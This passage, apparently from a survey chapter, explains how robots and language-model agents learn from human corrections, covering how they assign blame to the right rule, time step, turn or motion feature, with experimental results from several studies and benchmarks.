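| One r1 or r2 rule and one limit on a colour | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two rules, each of the r1 or r2 type | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three such rules | 288 | 126 | 38 |

In every run, the full agent made fewer mistakes than the agent that ignored the words. When the teacher pointed at the tower, the agent without words could learn only that blocks of roughly one shade must not go on blocks of roughly another. When the teacher pointed at another block, it could form a rule like r1 or r2 and estimate a limit on a colour by counting similar blocks in the tower. But each of its rules covered only shades close to those of the blocks involved, so it needed many rules. In the 2019 experiments, it accumulated 25 for a goal that contained only one. In those experiments, the full agent's advantage also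 seemed larger when three rules all mentioned red than when they had no colours in common, because it could reuse what it had learned about "red".

These results probably show the method at its best, because the simulated teacher's wording followed exactly the conventions that the agent assumed, and Appelgren and Lascarides had specified by hand which rules each sentence could express.

They then tested whether silence and references to earlier corrections helped. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Coherence, Symbol Grounding and Interactive Task Learning*, had already found that both could reduce mistakes, and that learning the colours slowed the agent down most. The 2020 averages were as follows.

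| Rules in the goal | Corrections only | With silence | With references back | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 23.6 | 22.3 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Three | 38.3 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| r1 and r2 for the same colours | 17.7 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.4 |

Silence helped in about three quarters of the runs. References back lowered the averages in every row, but they hardly changed the median run for goals with two or three assorted rules, so they may mainly have prevented a few very bad runs. They helped more consistently when the goal contained both r1 and r2 for the same pair of colours. Appelgren and Lascarides attribute this to the low prior, which makes the agent favour explanations with only one of the two rules, even though these goals contain both.

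Using all the evidence in a situation is impractical for the agent. Some goals limit the number of blocks of one colour, for example to three red blocks per tower. When the teacher says that a tower has too many, the block just placed must be red, and exactly three of the blocks below it must be red too. With one such rule in the goal, an agent that used only the top block made 6.1 mistakes on average, and one that considered the whole tower made 3.9. But considering the whole tower means checking every combination of red and non-red blocks, and each extra block doubles the number of combinations. When the researchers also included the blocks left on the table, to help tell r1 from r2 in some harder cases, there were about a million combinations and the agent kept running out of memory.

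### "No, do it gently"

The tower-building agent always carries out its chosen move correctly, so its mistakes come from misjudged colours or unknown rules. A physical robot can also do the right thing badly. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, use the example of a robot that wipes a table. It should wipe up almonds gently and slowly, but marker pen needs a quick, firm wipe. If the teacher says "No, wipe almonds gently and slowly", there are three possible sources of error, and more than one may apply:

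- **Perception:** the robot didn't recognise the almonds.
- **Rule:** it didn't know that almonds need a gentle, slow wipe.
- **Execution:** it meant to wipe gently and slowly, but its movement was not gentle and slow.

When a truthful teacher gives a full correction, the robot learns that the substance was almonds, that the rule holds, and that its movement was not both gentle and slow. It can therefore update its recognition, its rules and its idea of "gently" without deciding which of them caused the mistake. "No, do it gently" is harder to learn from because it doesn't mention the almonds, so the robot has to guess which feature of the situation calls for gentleness.

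The experiments replaced substances with coloured shapes, and wiping with abstract movements that varied in speed, energy and direction. Suppose the agent acts slowly on a red square and the teacher says "No, do it quickly". The rule could be that the agent should act quickly on red things, on squares, or only on red squares. The agent keeps a tally for and against each rule, and this correction counts in favour of all three. If it later acts slowly on a red heart and the teacher says "yes", that counts against the rule about red things but does not change the tallies for the other two.

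The correction also gives the agent a negative example of "quickly", the movement it has just made, and this agent stores negative examples. A "yes" can give it a positive example, provided it is already fairly confident that a rule required a quick movement in that situation.

In one experiment the teacher always gave full corrections, and in the other about half the corrections were partial. The table shows the average number of mistakes over 100 situations.

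| Agent | Some corrections partial | All corrections full |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses movements at random | 31 | 16 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 16 | 10 |
| Ignores negative examples | 22 | 10 |
| Ignores "yes" | 13 | 7 |
| Full model | 11 | 5 |

The full model made about twice as many mistakes when some corrections were partial, but so did the random agent. Since the random agent ignores the teacher, the rules in that experiment must have been harder to satisfy by chance. Relative to the random agent, the full model did almost as well with partial corrections, making 35 per cent as many mistakes, compared with 31 per cent when all corrections were full.

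When corrections were partial, an agent that used the teacher's words but discarded negative examples did worse than one that learned only from "yes" and "no". Appelgren and Lascarides are unsure why but suggest that, without negative examples, the agent may rarely have been confident enough to collect positive ones. Each average comes from only five runs, which varied widely, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The experiment counted only mistakes, so it can't show how often the agent identified the right rule from a partial correction.

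### Which source is usually to blame

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* gives some idea of how common each source of error is in newer robots. One annotator classified the instructions that two robot policies failed to carry out reliably in simulation, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5.

| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the instruction | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
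| Right object, but moved too far or too weakly, for example | 23% | 22% |
| Completed one step and abandoned the next | 5% | 7% |

These categories only roughly match perception, rule and execution, and the boundaries are partly conventional. For example, a robot asked for "the middle bowl" in a row might take the bowl in the middle of its camera image. The annotator counted this as a misunderstanding because the instruction described the bowl by its position. If the instruction had named the object directly, a wrong choice would have counted as a failure of perception.

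The researchers also tested a remedy for errors in how far or how hard a robot moves. They turned sentences such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into small adjustments to the robot's movement. After they moved a real robot's base, these adjustments raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 in 30 attempts to 30 in 30. The adjustments did not help with folding a shirt or stacking boxes, where the robot never got beyond the first step.

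Agents can make the teacher's job easier by showing where they went wrong. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026), an agent that doesn't recognise a part asks "Is there a dumper?", and the teacher shows it a labelled example. If it picks up the wrong part and explains "I meant to join this quad cabin", the teacher can correct the type of part. If the parts fit together but the goal forbids the combination, the teacher states the missing rule. *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (2024) uses a similar method for recognising objects, in which the learner explains a wrong answer by pointing out the parts it relied on and the teacher corrects the error in the explanation. This made learning considerably more efficient, although the benefit may depend on how well the learner already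 recognises parts.

### Late corrections and unknown rules

The tower-building agent depends on a teacher who objects to every mistake immediately and never objects to anything else. Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, relaxed this assumption by distinguishing whether the teacher uttered a correction from whether that correction fits the latest action, which the earlier agent had treated as the same thing. Their agent observes the utterance but has to infer whether the correction fits.

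In the earlier example, the probability of r1 reached 0.98. If the teacher missed a tenth of mistakes and wrongly objected to 5 per cent of correct moves, the same correction would raise it only to about 0.59. The agent had thought it unlikely that either rule was in the goal, so the correction could still plausibly be a false alarm.

In the experiments, teachers who overlooked indirect violations slowed the agent down but did not mislead it, since the corrections they gave were still reliable. Teachers who both missed direct violations and objected at the wrong time did more damage. An agent that trusted them completely sometimes failed to learn the task at all, whereas one that allowed for errors avoided most of these failures. But the researchers gave this second agent the teacher's true error rates, which a real agent would have to estimate. It learned to discount a badly timed correction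 but did not look for the earlier action the teacher might have meant. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting an agent check a correction against the world or reject it.

The fixed set of possible rules is a more serious limitation. The agent can learn new colour words, but it knows from the start what forms a rule can take. Suppose the real rule is that every red block needs a blue block somewhere below it, but not necessarily directly below. A teacher could naturally express this as "red blocks should be on blue blocks". But the coherence condition gives zero probability to every explanation except r1 and r2, so the agent could become certain of a rule that isn't in the goal.

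*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* avoids a fixed list by having a language model propose which features matter. In its experiment, participants typed corrections to a robot arm in their own words. Each participant had a set preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and gave five corrections in a row. The robot updated its behaviour after each correction and had learned the preference by the end. A language model can propose readings that no programmer listed, but unlike the tower-building agent, it is not guaranteed to exclude those that the situation makes impossible.

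## Finding the moment or step at fault

The tower-building agent could treat each correction as a comment on the block it had just placed, because the simulated teacher always spoke before the agent placed another. People watching a robot or a game at normal speed can't respond that quickly. The agent has often taken another action by the time they react, so if it always applies the correction to its latest action, it will often pick the wrong one.

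### Allowing for reaction time

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this delay in TAMER, a system that lets people train an agent using only signals of approval and disapproval, such as key presses or a spoken "yes" or "no". The agent learns to predict how much approval each action would earn in each situation, then picks the action it predicts will earn the most.

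When a signal arrives, TAMER divides the credit for it among recent actions according to how long people take to react. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. If an action began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it, the action's share of the credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = a to x = b.

This is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action, so the shares add up to 1.

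Suppose a trainer gives feedback at 10.0 seconds, and the trainer's reaction delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The trainer must be reacting to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. An action lasting from 9.0 to 9.4 seconds fills 0.2 seconds of that 0.6-second window and gets one third of the credit. The next action, from 9.4 to 9.9 seconds, fills the other 0.4 seconds and gets two thirds. Anything the agent does after 9.9 seconds gets no credit, because Knox and Stone assume nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds.

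The calculation also assumes that each signal refers to a single action. Knox and Stone accept that this will sometimes be wrong but expect little harm, since several actions share the credit anyway. However, sharing means that some credit nearly always goes to the wrong action. In one of their experiments, trainers taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the assumed delay was 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. No action could receive more than 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, of the credit, so over 60 per cent of every signal went to actions that the trainer was not judging. This probably mattered little for the car, which tends to push the same way for several actions in a row, but it would matter more for a robot that grips a cup and then tips it.

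Nineteen people trained the car, and across 20 attempts their agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement-learning program that learned alone. But Knox and Stone did not compare agents with and without the delay distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. TAMER ignores silence because the trainer may have stopped paying attention, whereas the tower-building agent could learn from it.

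*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applied the same way of dividing credit to spoken feedback. Whole sentences are harder to handle because they take longer to compose than a key press and can refer to something much earlier, as in "You shouldn't have offered a discount in the first place." TAMER drops older actions once the probability that the feedback refers to them is close to zero, so a correction like this would count against whatever the agent did in the last second or so.

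### Feedback about the next action

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), people who trained a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen used rewards both to judge what it had done and to steer what it would do next. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also found that people gave more positive feedback than negative.

Feedback about an action the agent has not yet taken breaks the assumption that feedback refers to past actions. If a trainer says "no" because the robot is about to reach for the wrong bowl, TAMER will penalise the actions that came just before, which may have been fine. A better estimate of the trainer's reaction time would not help, because a delay distribution assigns no probability to future actions.

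Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to accept guidance as well as rewards, and it learned significantly better on several measures with a second group of users. They later found that giving people a separate button for encouragement made them less likely to use the reward signal to encourage the robot. Ordinary language can make a similar distinction. "Don't use that bowl" refers to a future action and "You shouldn't have used that bowl" to a past one, though a bare "no" could refer to either.

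### A user's next reply

With a language-model agent, the delay before a correction is measured in turns rather than fractions of a second. The agent may search for a file, edit it and send it before the user says anything. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains such an agent from what follows each of its turns, whether a user's reply or a software tool's output.

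A judge model reads the agent's turn and the response to it, and extracts two signals. The evaluative signal is a rating of +1, 0 or −1. Requesting a change or rephrasing the original request counts as −1. The directive signal is a hint of one to three sentences about what the agent should have done, which the judge writes only if the response contains something useful. "Thanks, looks good" yields a rating but no hint, while "you should have checked the file first" yields both. The agent's own model is then shown the hint and acts as a "self-teacher", re-scoring the agent's original output. Training combines those scores with the rating.

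The system treats each response as referring to the turn just before it. For personal agents, the judge's instructions include only that turn and the response, so the judge could not blame an earlier turn even if the user's words clearly referred to one.

Suppose an agent emails a customer an apology offering a discount, then reports in the next turn that it has done so. The user replies, "You shouldn't have offered a discount." The judge is instructed to rate a turn positively if a tool ran without errors, so it would give the turn that contained the discount +1 because the email went out. The harmless report would get −1, and the hint about discounts would be attached to it. For agents that solve maths problems with tools, the judge also reads the earlier turns, but it still rates only the current one.

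Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions the agent needed before its first response satisfied the user three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee store lessons in memory instead of training the model.

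| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Ratings and hints worked better together than either did alone, but they were no faster than memory when each user had a separate model. The experiment also did little to test the assumption that a correction refers to the latest turn. Bold text, short grading and a cold tone are all visible in the answer the user has just read, so the latest turn was usually at fault.

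### Which evidence to attach to which step

In *What and When to Distill*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) treat the source of feedback and its placement as separate choices. They studied two simulated environments: ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by text, and WebShop, where it buys products that match a description. A typical ALFWorld run has about a dozen actions, of which only two or three change anything important.

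Their method, SERL, starts from GRPO, a common method that gives a whole attempt a single advantage. The advantage is positive if the attempt did better than other attempts at the same task and negative if worse. SERL keeps that sign but changes the size of the update for each action. A self-teacher is given feedback on the action and re-scores it. In a failed attempt, actions that score worse given the feedback get a larger penalty, and those that score better get a smaller one. SERL caps this adjustment and phases it out during training. It also adds a term that pulls the agent's actions directly towards the self-teacher's, so the reward doesn't fully determine the direction of learning.

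Li and colleagues then varied what the self-teacher saw.

| Feedback shown to the self-teacher | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Immediate response to the action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Next observation | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Rest of the run | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| A successful run and the immediate response | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| A successful run, the rest of the run and the immediate response | 76.1% | 77.0% |

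Adding the rest of the run to the best combination lowered ALFWorld success by more than 14 points. Li and colleagues attribute such results to later events that do not follow from any one action, which may lead a self-teacher to change how it rates unrelated actions.

To test placement, they compared attaching feedback to every step with giving shared feedback to each group of steps taken in similar situations. On WebShop, grouping raised the success rate for all six combinations of feedback sources they tried and lowered it for all three single sources. The differences were usually one or two points and never more than 3.4, so this choice of placement mattered less than the choice of source.

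Li and colleagues also replaced the raw feedback with a written diagnosis of the whole run. The agent reached 78.1 per cent on WebShop with Kimi-K2.6 as the judge, but only 69.2 per cent with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect that the smaller model could not fit the long shopping pages into its input, so it may have lost the evidence of what went wrong.

### Diagnosing each turn afterwards

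An immediate response is easy to match to an action, but that action may only be where the mistake became apparent. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that needs to identify a customer. Instead of asking for the customer's name, the agent makes one up and calls a search tool, which returns "user not found". The agent should not have been searching yet, but the error message makes the name look like the problem.

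In the HINT method, a reflector, by default the agent's own model, reads the whole run and its outcome after the run ends. It writes a short diagnosis of each turn where a comment would be useful. The self-teacher then re-scores each diagnosed turn. It is given the conversation up to that point, the tool's immediate response, the final outcome and the diagnosis, but none of the agent's later actions. Later evidence can therefore influence the judgement of an early turn without giving the self-teacher a sequence of actions to copy.

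Liu and colleagues measured where the training signal fell on turns in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool. When the self-teacher saw only the tool's response, 2.2 per cent of the signal fell on the tool's name and 39.8 per cent on the details the agent had entered. With HINT, 37.6 per cent fell on the name and 9.1 per cent on the details. The rest, more than half in both cases, fell on the agent's written reasoning rather than on the choice itself.

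The table gives success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters. The airline tasks tested agents trained on the retail tasks.

| Training | Retail service | Airline service | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Self-teacher sees the tool's response | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Self-teacher sees a successful run | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| Agent imitates the reflector's corrected actions | 29.1% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
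| GRPO | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| HINT | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

HINT attempted each task once, compared with eight times for GRPO, and used about half as much computing time on the retail tasks. Its lead over GRPO on the two service benchmarks is small. In a separate test with one training run for each setting, a self-teacher given only the diagnosis reached 33.9 per cent on the retail tasks, so the diagnosis accounts for most of HINT's improvement.

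In the HINT experiment, showing the self-teacher a successful run made the agent worse than no training, although a successful run was part of the best combination in SERL. The difference is probably due to SERL's final reward, which still determines whether an attempt is encouraged or discouraged. In HINT, the self-teacher alone determined this, and it favoured actions that matched the successful run even where they didn't suit the agent's situation. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a self-teacher without a reward reached only 33.3 per cent on ALFWorld and zero on WebShop.

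Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, also found only modest gains from showing a self-teacher the environment's response. When they trained the agent to predict these responses as well, an 8-billion-parameter model's success on customer-service tasks rose by 6.4 points. Learning to predict what an action will cause may help an agent work out which action caused a failure, but their main comparison measures task success rather than how well the agent identifies the action at fault.

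The reflector in HINT often made mistakes. One of the researchers checked 75 of its diagnoses by hand and judged 44 correct, 7 partly correct, 13 incorrect and 11 too empty to use. A diagnosis counted as partly correct if, for example, it found a real problem but blamed the wrong turn. The reflector repeatedly blamed the latest turn instead of the earlier decision that had led to it, an error that OpenClaw-RL's assumption would also produce. HINT can tolerate some bad diagnoses because the agent never imitates them directly. When the agent was trained to imitate the reflector's corrected actions, its retail success was 5.8 points lower than HINT's.

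### After the mistake

Once an agent has made a serious mistake, advice about the original plan may no longer apply. Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distill Until Divergence*, examined failed runs in which a separate model had identified the earliest decisive error that the agent never corrected. They gave a self-teacher a summary of a good approach to the task and compared its re-scoring of each turn with an independent estimate of how good the action was. The correlation between the two was 0.59 before the error and 0.01 after it.

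Huang and Zhu's method therefore stops the guidance at the error. Turns before the error receive the summary of a good approach, the faulty turn receives a specific correction, and later turns receive neither, though they are still trained on the final outcome. To test whether the location of the error mattered, Huang and Zhu also placed the boundary at a random turn.

| Guidance in failed runs | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
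|---|---|---|
| Changes at the diagnosed error, then stops | 80.8% | 79.1% |
| Changes at a random turn, then stops | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Both kinds of guidance on every turn | 76.0% | 76.9% |

The random boundary did worse than no boundary, so attaching a correction to the wrong step did more harm in these tests than spreading it over the whole run. The tests used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't fit.

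An agent can also avoid choosing a single step. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the training signal among all turns in proportion to how much each turn's scores change once the self-teacher is shown what happened next. If three equally long turns change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These weights worked better than equal ones on ALFWorld and WebShop. Like TAMER, the method weights several candidates, but its weights are not probabilities that a turn was at fault. Zheng and colleagues point out that a large change does not mean the turn caused the failure.

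### Naming the faulty step in a log

Several benchmarks test whether a model can find the step at fault. The best known, Who&When (2025), contains 184 logs of failed runs, many of them by teams of agents. The model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

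*DeFA* (2026) reports results for a simple method in which a model goes through the log step by step. Across three sets of results, the method named the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of logs but the exact step in only 22 to 27 per cent. It came within one step in about 42 per cent and within three steps in about 60 per cent. Getting within three steps is easier than it sounds, because in a ten-step log a guess of step 5 is within three steps of every step from 2 to 8.

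More elaborate methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) traces a failure to its source by following the dependencies between steps. Its best scores depend on whether an algorithm or people designed the team of agents.

| Logs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Teams designed by an algorithm | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Teams designed by hand | 73.0% | 29.1% |

FALAT's step scores were 8.7 and 5.2 points higher than AgenTracer's, although AgenTracer had been trained on 2,500 failed runs with the faulty steps marked, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Small models used on their own scored close to zero at identifying the exact faulty step. Larger models did well on some kinds of log but badly on others, so size alone did not solve the problem.

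*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it compared scored lower at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. Identifying the agent is easier partly because there are fewer agents than steps. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) leaves out agent scores because a model can do well by always guessing the agent that appears most often.

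Step scores can mislead in a similar way. If 30 of 100 logs went wrong at the first step, a program that always answered "the first step" would score 30 per cent without reading any of them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes subtracting the score of the best fixed answer (always first, always middle or always last). In this hypothetical example, a model that scored 35 per cent would be left with 5 points.

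The idea of a single decisive step is also a simplification. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another benchmark, TRAIL, in which people marked 841 errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run. With that many errors, annotators may reasonably disagree about which one was decisive.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids much of this uncertainty by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with 18 types of error, and each failure can be traced to the inserted error because the run had succeeded without it. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those agents make themselves. In all of these benchmarks, the model has to work from the log and the fact that the run failed, which is closer to hearing "That's wrong"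 than "You should have checked the file first." The scores therefore measure how well models find a faulty step without help from a user's words.

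## Finding the goal, feature or movement a robot should change

A robot that has traced a correction to the right moment still has to work out what was wrong with its motion. An arm carrying a cup of coffee has a height, a speed, a tilt and a distance from the nearest person, and someone who changes one of these will often change others by accident. Researchers first developed a formula for this problem for robots that people correct by hand, and several later systems that learn from language build on it.

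### Pushes that change too much

Most robots treat a push as a disturbance. They give way, then return to the path they had planned. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treated a push as evidence of what the person wants. Their robot scores a path ξ by a weighted sum of its features,

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …,

where Φᵢ(ξ) is the amount of feature i along the path and θᵢ is its weight. The robot follows the path with the highest score. It knows which features exist but not how much the person cares about each. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the bent path as the one the person would have preferred.

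The simplest rule then changes every weight in proportion to the change in its feature:

new θᵢ = old θᵢ + α × [Φᵢ(bent path) − Φᵢ(planned path)],

where α sets the size of the step. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning. It treats everything the push changed as intentional.

Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that a person means to change only one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and applies the formula only to that feature's weight. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

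Picking the largest change is a shortcut. Raising one weight can alter several features of the best path, so ideally the robot would look for the weight whose effects best match the whole pattern of changes. That takes too long to compute while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues assumed that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The features also have to share a scale, because otherwise a change in tilt measured in degrees would nearly always look larger than a change in height measured in metres.

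Suppose a robot scores paths by how close the cup is to the table and how upright it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with a weight of 0 for closeness and 0.5 for uprightness, and α is 0.5. A person who wants the cup lower pushes the arm down. This raises closeness by 0.4 but also tilts the cup, which lowers uprightness by 0.2. A clumsier push might raise closeness by only 0.2 and lower uprightness by 0.3. These invented numbers give the following weights.

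| | Weight on closeness | Weight on uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | 0.50 |
| First push, all features updated | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| First push, one feature updated | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Clumsier push, all features updated | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Clumsier push, one feature updated | 0 | 0.35 |

After the first push, both robots have learned to carry the cup lower, but the one that updated every feature now gives less weight to avoiding spills. After the clumsier push, the robot that updates only one feature does worse, because it attributes the whole correction to the tilt and learns nothing about height, while the other robot learns at least something about it.

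Losey and colleagues compared the rules with a simulated person who wanted a cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person had to intervene at 5.24 time steps with the all-features rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the rules gave the same result.

They then had 12 people correct a real robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. In one task the arm's only error was holding the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each person tried both rules on both tasks, knowing which features the robot tracked and which rule it was using.

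| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better |
| Final angle of the cup | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Final height of the cup | All-features rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-feature rule | Fewer with one-feature rule |

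Participants also felt that the one-feature robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing and need correcting again. However, the choice of rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed. The poor result for height in the simpler task surprised the researchers. It may have occurred because, as in the example above, the one-feature robot discarded what the push showed about height whenever an accidental tilt exceeded the change in height.

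Some side effects are unavoidable, and the person plans to fix them with the next push. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, give the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can only push one arm at a time. Pushing it away from an obstacle brings the arms closer together, so a robot that interprets this push by itself will infer that the person wants the bag squeezed. Their robot interprets the pushes as a sequence, looking for weights that explain the whole series, including the awkward positions in between, and under which the person did not waste effort. In their experiments, people conveyed their goals better to this robot than to one that treated each push as independent, or one that compared only the first and last paths.

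### When the robot lacks the feature

Both update rules assume that the person cares about something the robot already tracks. If the robot tracks only the distance to the table and someone pushes the arm to keep a mug upright, neither rule can identify the mug's angle as the target of the correction. The robot will still detect some change in height and learn from that.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot first estimate how well its features explain the push. They assume that people don't exert themselves more than they need to. If someone wanted the cup lower, they would push more or less straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways and lowers the cup only slightly was probably meant to do something else. The robot's confidence in its own explanation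 is

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)],

where ‖u‖ is the strength of the actual push and ‖u\*‖ is the strength of the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constants k and λ stand for the number of dimensions of the push and how much people mind the effort. If a push of strength 3 would have been enough, a push of 3.5 leaves a difference of 3.25 between the squares and a push of 5 leaves a difference of 16. The robot is therefore about five times as confident about the gentler push.

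To interpret these values, the researchers collected pushes from people they had told what to correct, so they knew whether the robot's features could explain each push. The robot uses this record to help estimate the probability that a new push is about a feature it tracks, then multiplies the usual update by that probability. In the cup example, a push that would normally add 0.2 to the weight on closeness would add only 0.02 if the robot put the probability at 10 per cent.

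In a demonstration with the mug, a robot that assumed it could explain every push learned false weights for the distance to the table, and its arm began to oscillate. With the new rule, the robot learned very little from the same kind of push and kept moving smoothly. It still learned as well as before from pushes that were about height.

The method fails when a known feature explains a push meant to correct something else. A person who straightens a mug by pressing down on one side might also lower the arm efficiently, so the robot could treat the push as a correction to the arm's height. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots track more features, because one of them is then more likely to fit by coincidence. The robot would then need many varied corrections before it could tell that no single explanation fits them all.

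Learning less also leaves the person's problem unsolved, since the robot still hasn't learned to keep the mug upright. The person's words can supply the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a system called FLEX, which uses a language model to check whether the robot's current features cover what the person has said. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. FLEX can then broaden features that are too specific, before checking each feature and removing any that no longer seem relevant.

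Separating these steps helped. In seven small navigation scenarios, scored from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, FLEX averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. When the same language model rewrote the whole list of features in a single step, the averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, with the lowest in the scenario that only required adding one feature. A system that could only add features matched FLEX in that scenario but scored 0.69 when the correction called for all three kinds of edit, partly because it kept features that were no longer relevant.

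FLEX uses a correction only to decide which features matter, and learns their weights from demonstrations. If a robot is already avoiding the laptop and someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores "even further", which is the point of the correction. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but fails for personal or unusual ones.

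### From praise and blame to features

People often criticise a robot without naming any feature. Sumers and colleagues built a program that learns from such messages in their shape-collecting game. It first separates the sentiment of a message from the features concerned. If the message is an evaluation, the program applies the sentiment to everything the learner has just collected. If it is a description, such as "I think Yellow is bad", the program applies the sentiment only to the features named. For an instruction about the past, such as "Top left would have been better", it applies the sentiment to the objects in the place mentioned.

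The program treats the sentiment s as a noisy sum of the values of those features:

s = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise.

Here wᵢ is the value the teacher places on feature i, such as being a pink triangle, and fᵢ is that feature's share of the message. Losey and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum, with the push in place of sentiment. After each message, the program uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the wᵢ values.

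Suppose the learner collects two pink triangles worth 2 points each and a yellow square worth −9. The teacher says "Not a good move", which the program scores as −10. Two thirds of the objects were pink triangles, so the program attributes two thirds of the message to them. With the researchers' settings and no earlier evidence, it would lower its estimate for pink triangles by 11.6 and for yellow squares by 5.8, even though the pink triangles were slightly good. If the teacher had said "I think Yellow is bad", it would not have lowered its estimate for pink triangles. A program that uses only evaluations can still correct this mistake over several rounds, provided the learner collects different combinations of objects.

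Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" version with two assumptions about how people talk. If a message named a feature or place without sentiment, as in "pink circles", the program treated it as approval. If a message left a feature out, the program lowered that feature's value, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. A third program, a small neural network, had no such rules and learned to predict the values from the recorded games.

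The researchers then recruited 148 more people and paired each with one of the three programs for ten rounds. Each round had 20 objects in four corners, and the learner had time to reach only one corner. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sentiment and features only | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| With the pragmatic assumptions | 42.8% |
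| People, in the original games | 44.3% |

The human learners could also see their own scores, which the programs were not given, so the pragmatic program may have been even closer to people at interpreting the messages. Its assumptions helped most with descriptive messages. In a separate test using only these, it scored 58.2 per cent, compared with 40.6 per cent for the version without the assumptions. The neural network did poorly on negative descriptions, such as a complaint about a colour, because they were rare in its training data.

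Assuming approval when someone names a feature without explicit sentiment suits a game in which most people give tips about what to collect. It would be riskier for a robot that mainly hears complaints. Someone who shouts "The cup!" as the robot's arm swings towards the edge of a table does not mean that cups are good.

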